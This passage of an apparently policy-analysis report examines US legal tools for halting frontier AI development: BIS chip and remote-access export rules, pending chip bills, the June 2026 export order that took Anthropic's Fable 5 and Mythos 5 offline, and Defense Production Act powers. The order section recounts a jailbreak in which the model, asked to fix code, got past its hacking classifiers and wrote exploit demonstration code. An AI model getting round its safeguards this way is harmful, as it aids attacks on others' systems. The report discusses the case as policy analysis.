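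BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced a scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also publicly complained about the delay. BIS listed six related companies the same day, including Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had prepaid to rent computing capacity. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips. The additions that day were BIS's first since October 2025, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

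Nvidia cut off Megaspeed 17 months before BIS restricted all of Megaspeed's suppliers. Part of the delay may have been necessary to protect a criminal investigation, but enforcing a halt would require faster action, because a developer with 29,000 H100s could finish about five training runs of 10^26 operations in 17 months.

### Control over rented chips

The interim rule of 16 November deals with customers who use chips without taking possession of them. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia and neighboring countries, which became leading importers of the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how data centers there grew to meet this demand.

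Under the rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center abroad that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies from China or another restricted country. A cluster of that size would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed, so the limit applies long before a customer can train a frontier model. BIS counts the combined capacity of linked data centers, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by spreading work across sites. If a data center refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

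The rule also covers chips that a data center already has. When an operator starts using them for restricted customers, BIS treats this as a new transfer that needs a license. Operators that were already serving such customers have until about 17 February 2027 to get a license. They can keep serving "commercial recommender systems", such as software that ranks products for an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

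For a halt, the most useful part of BIS's record is its power to license a change of use. On the same theory, BIS could require a license before anyone used American chips abroad to train a model above a stated size. But the theory treats a change of use as an in-country transfer, which can happen only in a foreign country, so it would not cover data centers in the United States.

The reporting requirements are also useful because they will gradually give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a register of new American-owned chips in five countries. BIS now requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in the United States. To use the exemption, suppliers must file monthly reports on the buyer, destination, product, quantity and total processing performance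 (TPP). BIS can extend the requirement to other countries.

The legal basis is less secure. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over rented computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether ECRA authorizes every part of the new rule. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already barred much of this rental business, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as contestable. If BIS used the same legal theory to stop a large training run, the company affected would have a strong reason to sue.

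*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. A president can evidently get BIS to issue a rule when other departments want it more than the Commerce Department does. Enforcing this rule will still depend on BIS's own staff.

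### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon write several of these controls into law. House and Senate leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the final fiscal 2027 defense bill, and Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the banking committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the negotiations. Neither chamber had passed the final text by then, and the White House could still lobby for changes, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

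| Bill | What it would do | Value for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | High, because inspectors could use the same technology for any chip |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, first through talks with allies and then by applying American controls abroad | Some, if the halt is international or China refuses to join |
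| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, and limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips overseas | Little directly, because it mainly protects an American lead |

The Chip Security Act would do the most to help enforce a halt. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use software that can track processors' locations for government audits. The bill covers only exported chips, but manufacturers may prefer to build location tracking into every chip they sell. A later government would then need only legal authority to track chips in the United States.

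The MATCH Act deals with China's future chip supply. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, and under the revised bill companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China. If the United States refused permission, Chinese factories would gradually struggle to maintain production. That would weaken the argument that China would overtake the United States during an American halt, but not refute it, because Chinese developers would keep the chips they already had.

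The AI OVERWATCH Act is mainly about competition. Eastland describes an export ban of at least 18 months on chips at Blackwell's level, one generation beyond the H200, while Lau and colleagues say the revised bill would permanently ban exports of the most advanced chips. Either version would prevent BIS from approving Blackwell sales as it did H200 sales. A statute on remote access could also remove some of the doubt about the November rule. But American developers could still buy the same chips without limit.

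Lawmakers circulated language from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act, in November, but Eastland does not list it among the measures that leaders cleared for the defense bill. The three cleared measures would give BIS firmer control over chips abroad, but no power to stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

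## The June 2026 export order that took two models offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off all users, including Americans, from two finished models in under five hours. The department cannot, however, require a license to train a model in a state such as Texas.

### From a jailbreak to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organizations to defend computer networks. Fable 5 was the public version, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of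 Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use an earlier Mythos model. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

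Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, raised the immediate alarm. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof," a White House official said in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.

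On Friday officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national-security threat without giving details. David Sacks, the White House adviser, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

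Lutnick signed the order after Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had failed to persuade Amodei. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that an order issued by letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

### The evidence and CAISI's part in it

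Lutnick's letter named a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. His description of the risk closely follows the wording of the regulation he cited, and he offered no facts to support it. The letter is therefore compatible with Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story that reports he gave no basis for the restrictions.

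In a statement that night, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence (reproduced in Davison, 2026, *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*). The company had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and the model found a few minor vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

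More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", which Anthropic had shared with her. Officials thought the jailbreak was much more serious. Sacks, as quoted by Rozenshtein, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not learn what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with it. Since the government has not published its own assessment, outsiders have only the tests by Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down.

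CAISI should have been able to settle the dispute. When a representative asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. No CAISI finding from before the order has become public. Its known involvement came afterwards, when its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

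### The terms on which the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

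In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

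Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power for testing them. That access would help officials judge whether a halt was necessary, but none of the published commitments limits what Anthropic can train or how fast.

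### How showing something to a foreigner becomes an export

BIS's regulations treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the company as having sent it to Canada. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens or green card holders.

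Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the tool BIS had used on Nvidia in 2022. He required an individual license before Anthropic exported either model to any destination or released it to any foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions he cited:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22**, a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because there is an unacceptable risk of such use.
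- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, a part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation concerns countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order also covered a British hospital and a Canadian programmer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that earlier letters, mostly about semiconductor sales to China, had targeted specific customers. The statute calls for several departments to help identify an emerging technology before Commerce controls it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required interagency and public-notice process. Kessler's later testimony suggests that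 Lutnick had not, although Kessler maintained that the letter needed no interagency review.

The larger dispute is over what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein separates three possible targets.

| Target of the control | Who would lose access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Relatively minor, since weights are technology that someone can copy and hand over |
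| Use of the running model | All foreign users, wherever they are | Users never receive the weights or source code |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who request them | BIS would have to identify the controlled items that the outputs help someone develop or use |

Lutnick's letter named the models and did not single out particular outputs, so the order depended mainly on treating use as an export. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer over the internet. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, consistent with its earlier advice that renting out computing power is not an export. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

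The government's best answer is that a foreign user could copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the exemption for object code makes this argument hard to win, because BIS doesn't treat sharing object code as a release of technology, even though reverse engineering the code can reveal the technology. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that export law didn't already cover remote use.

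Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", according to Herrera and Nolan. The letter's text mostly supports Bullock, because it based a worldwide ban on a narrow regulation.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Citizens and permanent residents in the United States could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic cut them off because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address may show that a customer is in Chicago, but not whether the customer is a US citizen or a visiting student from France. Under ECRA, someone who willfully exports without a license faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, so Anthropic had a strong incentive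 not to guess its customers' nationality.

A company that already checked passports or residence documents could have kept serving verified Americans. It would also have needed its business customers to do similar checks, because many people use a model through another company's software. A bank's programming tool, for instance, might send requests to Fable 5 on behalf of staff in ten countries. National Law Review advised companies to find every such connection, including automated agents, and work out which foreign employees could reach a controlled model.

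Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. With a nationality check, Legion's American staff could have kept using the models while the Canadians lost access. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A nationality check would not have helped the British testers, who needed a license.

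A second order might therefore have much less effect. Developers now have a reason to build nationality checks in advance, and any that do could comply while still serving their American customers. A government that wants to take a model offline for everyone can't count on developers still lacking those checks.

### What a court could review

Because ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can't use the latter to argue that an export order was arbitrary or ignored the evidence. It can still bring constitutional claims. It can also claim that officials plainly exceeded their powers under ECRA, but courts rarely accept this. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend BIS's restrictions on a subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong clothing maker, because Esquel had not shown that BIS had violated a clear command in ECRA.

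Legion sued on 23 June and said it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarizes Legion's claim that the order exceeded the authority granted by both ECRA and IEEPA, the emergency powers law. IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. Anthropic did not join the suit and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

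The order was lifted a week later, and a court may dismiss a case as moot if it has nothing left to decide. In a dispute over arms-export licenses, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment after the State Department gave up its policy of denying the exporter's applications. Legion could reply that Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the order. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List even though the government had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list.

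Short orders are therefore hard to challenge, and an administration can often lift one before a judge rules. If a halt lasted for years, a judge would eventually have to decide whether using a model is an export, and the government would probably be relying on an untested legal theory.

### Speech and due process

The First Amendment argument starts from the claim that computer code is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a license to publish encryption software. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. Federal appeals courts still disagree about when code counts as speech. Fable 5's users would have a separate claim, because they used it to read and write, and the amendment protects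 a right to receive information.

The government can reply that it was controlling a hacking tool, not anybody's opinions. Courts give the government more room when a rule targets what software does instead of what it expresses. They also defer to it on national security, as the Supreme Court did in January 2025 when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. But Congress passed that law after years of debate, whereas Lutnick acted within a day. His order also stopped foreign users from drafting contracts and translating letters, which posed no hacking risk. The new classifier blocked the reported technique without shutting down the model, so a judge could reasonably ask why the government had not first demanded a similar fix.

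Lutnick's order formally restricted only foreign persons, and foreigners outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights. The government could argue that Anthropic was responsible for the effect on Americans, but that defense would be weaker if the company could not check nationality and had to switch off its models to comply.

Anthropic could also have argued that the administration was punishing it for its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that it vindicated the Pentagon's break with the company. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached Mythos's level of danger. That would be a legitimate reason to treat Anthropic differently, but the government would have to support it with test results.

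The due process argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to answer before the government takes its property. In 2014 the same federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, should have seen the unclassified evidence against it before President Obama ordered it to sell its wind farm projects in Oregon. Anthropic was given a phone call and 90 minutes, but no written evidence.

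The government has two replies. In an emergency, it may act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards, as health officials do when they seize spoiled food. Courts have also long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Both replies would be less persuasive in a long halt, because officials would have had time for a hearing and a company forbidden to train a model in the United States would lose more than its foreign trade.

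Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to how the government had used that power and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Officials thought caution was more important. A person familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it fixed the problem. This is the better of the government's arguments, because a short pause would have harmed Anthropic much less than the 18 days that followed.

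### From one company's models to a halt

BIS could send similar letters to all the leading developers in one afternoon, without new legislation or the hundreds of extra agents it has requested. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that developers who bypass the voluntary testing in the June 2 order now know BIS can restrict their models.

A halt would also need a rule for deciding which models to stop. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two possible tests. Under an incremental-risk test, the government restricts a model only if that model gives an adversary abilities that other models don't already provide. Under a capability-based test, the government can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if many others have it too. Anthropic's defense relied on the incremental-risk test, since weaker models could do what Amazon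 had made Fable 5 do. A halt would need something closer to the capability-based test, because otherwise each developer could argue that a rival's model already had the same abilities.

An administration official came close to stating such a rule by telling Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. But this was a comment to a reporter, and it concerned the release of models rather than their training. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Even then, developers could have kept training better models for their own use.

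BIS could also require a license before any foreign person saw the weights, source code or technical plans of a model above a stated size. Such a rule could even keep foreign employees out of meetings, because explaining controlled technology aloud can count as releasing it. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, about the same share as had earned it in the United States. Many of them are now permanent residents or citizens, so the rule would not affect them.

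Barring employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents would slow a developer down, perhaps badly for several months while it reorganized, but it would not stop a training run that the remaining staff could supervise. It would also select people by immigration status, which has little to do with how dangerous their work is. Some of those barred would be specialists who make models safer, and others might take their knowledge to a foreign laboratory.

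The power would probably be more useful as leverage. BIS can attach conditions to export licenses, so it could let a developer keep its foreign customers and staff if the developer stopped training larger models. In June, Anthropic made promises that no statute required so that it could get its models back online. A company with a worldwide business might accept stricter terms, at least for a while. But a court could find that BIS was using its control over exports to regulate something Congress had never authorized it to regulate. A developer with few foreign customers would also have less to lose by refusing.

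Models with public weights are largely beyond this power. BIS's regulations exclude software that its owner has already published for anyone to copy. Harvard Law Review suggests Anthropic might have invoked that exclusion for Fable 5, though the argument seems weak because the public could use the model but not copy it. The exclusion applies much more clearly to open-weight models. BIS might try to stop a developer from publishing the weights, but it would then face the strongest form of the speech argument. After publication, a letter to the developer would not stop existing copies from running.

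The power also doesn't cover citizens and permanent residents who train a model on chips in the United States and keep it for themselves, because they export nothing. ECRA lets BIS restrict some activities of Americans directly, but only those connected with certain weapons, foreign military-intelligence services and a few similar matters. Few frontier developers could now avoid exporting, since they depend on foreign researchers and sell to customers around the world. But a developer that expected a long series of export orders could move its most advanced training into a separate unit staffed only by Americans.

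## Whether the Defense Production Act could stop work as well as speed it

Export law gives the government little power over a company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it there. The Defense Production Act applies to domestic companies whether or not they export anything. Congress passed it in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War, and presidents have since used it mostly to increase production.

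### What remains of the act

The original act had seven titles. Levin (2025) explains in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that Congress let four lapse after the Korean War. Those four covered requisitioning property, setting prices and wages, settling labor disputes and controlling credit. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two powers. The priority power lets the government require a company to accept an order and fill it before all others. The Department of Health and Human Services used it in April 2020 to buy 30,000 ventilators from General Motors. The allocation power in section 101 lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president sees fit.

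Title III lets the federal government use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. The president normally has to find that the product is essential to national defense, that industry won't supply it in time without help, and that federal support is the most practical remedy. Title III gives the president no power to stop work, but the government could use it to pay for chips with built-in location checks, which a halt would need.

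Title VII holds the definitions and two powers that matter here: section 705, on demanding information, and section 708, on agreements between companies.

Under President Obama's 2012 order, the commerce secretary allocates chips and data centers, and the energy secretary allocates electricity. Another official must first determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. For programs other than military and energy ones, that official is the secretary of homeland security. The act's definition of national defense covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a halt meant to prevent AI attacks on the power grid would fit it much better than one meant to protect jobs.

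### Denying chips, buildings and power

On its face, the allocation power is broad enough to support a halt. A president could allocate chips only on condition that the buyer trains nothing above a stated size, or could reserve data centers for other uses. The Commerce Department's rules also support this reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* carries out Title I for industrial goods, and since 2014 its allocation rules have provided for "directives", which can require a company to stop making an item or forbid it to use particular materials, services or facilities.

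Section 101(b) bars the government from using Title I to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless the president makes two findings. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controlling general distribution.

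The findings the Act requires would fit a halt poorly. AI chips may well be scarce, but the government would be imposing a halt because it objected to how other people were using them, not because it lacked chips for its own use.

| What the government would withhold | How the act classes it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Materials | The two findings, if the order covers the market generally |
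| Data-center space and rented computing | Facilities and services | "Allocate" may not cover forbidding a use without assigning another |
| Electricity | Energy | The section that designates energy a critical material grants no new power to ration electricity |

An order about data centers looks strongest legally, because the limit in section 101(b) mentions only materials, and a directive to a few named operators would not obviously control their general distribution. The operators could reply that the act defines materials to include services connected with their use, so the limit also covers renting out chips.

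Using the Act to cut off a data center's electricity would be harder. U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* sets out a separate power to allocate equipment and services "in order to maximize domestic energy supplies", but cutting off a data center reduces demand without adding to supply. The government might have more success with the transformers and gas turbines that a new site needs, since those are ordinary materials.

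The word "allocate" poses a problem for all these routes because it normally means deciding who gets something. The government would most naturally use the power to take computing from private developers and give it to the Pentagon. A court would probably accept that, but it would change who trained models without reducing the amount of training. To halt training, the government would have to leave the computing idle or limit it to other work, such as running existing models.

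The commerce regulation also reserves allocation for cases in which priority orders can't meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the economy, and it says that an allocation order should not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. The few developers at the frontier would surely cite that limit. But BIS wrote these restrictions and can amend them, and the DPA allows it to skip the usual 30-day comment period in urgent circumstances.

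Using the priority power to halt AI development by filling data centers with government work would be expensive. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. The fund that pays for Title III may carry over at most $750 million from one year to the next, enough to rent those chips for about five months. The leading developers together have far more than 100,000 chips, and the government would also have to show that it needed the computing for an approved defense program.

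Enforcement would depend on judges. The penalties for willfully disobeying a Title I order are as small as those for refusing a section 705 survey, but the government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that ignores one risks contempt. Section 707, listed in FEMA's *Defense Production Act 2018* (2020) under "Liability for Compliance with Invalid Regulations", protects a company from damages for following an order that a court later strikes down. A cloud company ordered to cut off a developer could therefore do so without worrying much about a lawsuit for breach of contract.

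### The gold mines

The government has used an allocation power to close a lawful industry before. In October 1942 the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208, which gave all but the smallest gold mines seven days to stop opening up new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The country needed copper more than gold, and the board wanted the mines' equipment and workers for more useful work. It lifted the order in mid-1945.

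The board's authority came from the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the president allocate material or facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. Congress used almost the same words in the DPA in 1950, and a government lawyer could argue that it knew by then what those words had allowed the board to do.

Several mine owners sued for compensation and won in the Court of Claims. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton wrote that the government had not occupied or used the mines, and that the board had made a reasoned decision that gold mining wasted resources in wartime. He considered temporary economic restrictions insignificant beside the other sacrifices of war. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that forcing the mines to close had the same practical effect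 as temporarily taking them over.

The decision would help the government defend a halt against claims for compensation. AI developers would also be better off than the mine owners were, because they could keep selling access to existing models. But Burton relied heavily on the war, and the owners sought money rather than permission to reopen. The case therefore gives much less support to the view that the DPA would authorize a halt in peacetime.

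The government used Title I to prohibit some activities within months of the DPA's passage. In October 1950 the National Production Authority, an agency in the Commerce Department, banned construction of new places of amusement, including bowling alleys, dance halls and racetracks. Early in 1951 it began to require permission for most commercial building. Other orders limited manufacturers' civilian use of aluminum and copper to a percentage of what they had used in the first half of 1950.

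The controls also had a purpose that a halt would lack, since the metal saved on bowling alleys went into weapons. Congress added the limit on civilian markets in 1953, as the Korean War was ending, which suggests it did not want such controls to become routine.

The federal government has used the allocation power since the Cold War ended, contrary to LawAI's memo. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) relied on it to bar exports of certain masks and medical gloves without the agency's approval. This was a peacetime prohibition, but it again kept a scarce product for people who needed it.

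This record would matter in court. In the February 2026 tariff case, the court held it against the government that no earlier president had used the emergency powers law to impose tariffs. A president who used the DPA to stop AI training could cite the gold mines and the bowling alleys as precedents. The companies would answer that nobody has used Title I to suppress a technology because it was dangerous, and that Congress should decide a question this important.

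### The steel mills

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

At the time, the DPA let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers admitted he had not met its conditions and called the procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. In a concurring opinion that courts still follow, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

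A president could not seize data centers under the DPA today because the requisition power has lapsed. An allocation order would have a stronger legal basis than Truman's steel seizure, since it would at least rest on a statute in force. Its legal basis would be weaker, and closer to Truman's, if Congress had recently considered and refused to grant a power to halt AI training, or if Title I had expired.

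### The act in 2026

The administration has actively used the DPA this year to expand production rather than stop it. On 20 April Trump issued determinations that opened Title III money to coal, natural gas and other energy supply projects. Budget records on OpenOMB's *Defense Production Act* page show an initial $500 million for the Energy Department, later raised to $910 million. In October the department announced up to $150 million for refineries in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Two weeks later Trump declared petroleum production essential to national defense, which could open up federal funding for fossil fuel projects, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for DPA work in fiscal 2027, including $5.6 billion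 for missiles and munitions.

Experts told CBS News that Defense Production Act money for refineries was unlikely to do much about fuel prices, partly because the United States already makes more fuel than it uses (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the latest project funded under the act, a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026) complains in the Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have defined national defense ever more broadly to subsidize industries they favor.

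A supporter of a halt could argue that if national defense covers a pipeline to New York, it should also cover preventing an AI system from attacking the power grid. Courts have had few chances to decide how broad the definition is, because companies seldom sue over money they receive. A company ordered to abandon a training run would have reason to sue.

The government came closest to using the act against an AI developer in February 2026, in a dispute over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted them available for every lawful purpose. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of the week to agree. Officials said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon might invoke the act to compel the company,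 or declare it a military supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defense work.

Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated its model as essential. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth chose the supply-chain label, which Anthropic later challenged in court, and did not use the DPA.

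It isn't clear that the DPA would have worked. Levin notes that the Title I regulations contain practical exemptions from the duty to accept a priority order. One lets a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied a model without those restrictions.

The threat shows that the Pentagon wants to use frontier models itself, so any president who used Title I to stop training would face pressure to exempt military projects. The act would make such exemptions easy because it gives defense needs first claim on everything it covers. The same powers would let a president order a developer to stop training models for its customers but continue training them for the Pentagon.

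### An agreement to slow down

Section 708 avoids most of these problems because the companies would have to consent. A developer can pause on its own without anyone's permission, but competitors that agree to pause together are agreeing to restrict output, which antitrust law treats about as severely as price-fixing. Customers could sue for three times their losses, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges.

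An approved agreement under section 708 gives companies a defense. The process has several steps:

1. The president finds that current conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", in the words of the U.S. Code, or to programs that prepare for it.
2. An official whom the president has chosen consults the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, then invites companies to meetings that the government runs and records.
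3. The companies and the official draft the agreement. They can add "plans of action", which set out how members will carry it out.
4. The attorney general finds in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
5. The agreement takes effect for up to five years and can be renewed.

The finding in the first step is easier to make than the findings required for allocation. The president does not have to show that anything is scarce, only that conditions "may" pose a threat. But an agreement has to address the threat that justifies it, so a finding about missile production or oil would be of little use to AI developers. The president would need to find that AI development itself, or what hostile users might do with it, could endanger national defense.

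Suppose the leading developers agreed to limit growth in the computing power of their largest training runs to a doubling each year. If those runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, after three years they would be 8 times their present size instead of 64 times. A plan of action could require members to report their runs to a government monitor and test each model before starting the next. The defense covers federal antitrust law, similar state laws and, during an emergency, some claims for breach of contract. A company loses the defense if it departs from the agreement's terms, and it has to prove that it complied.

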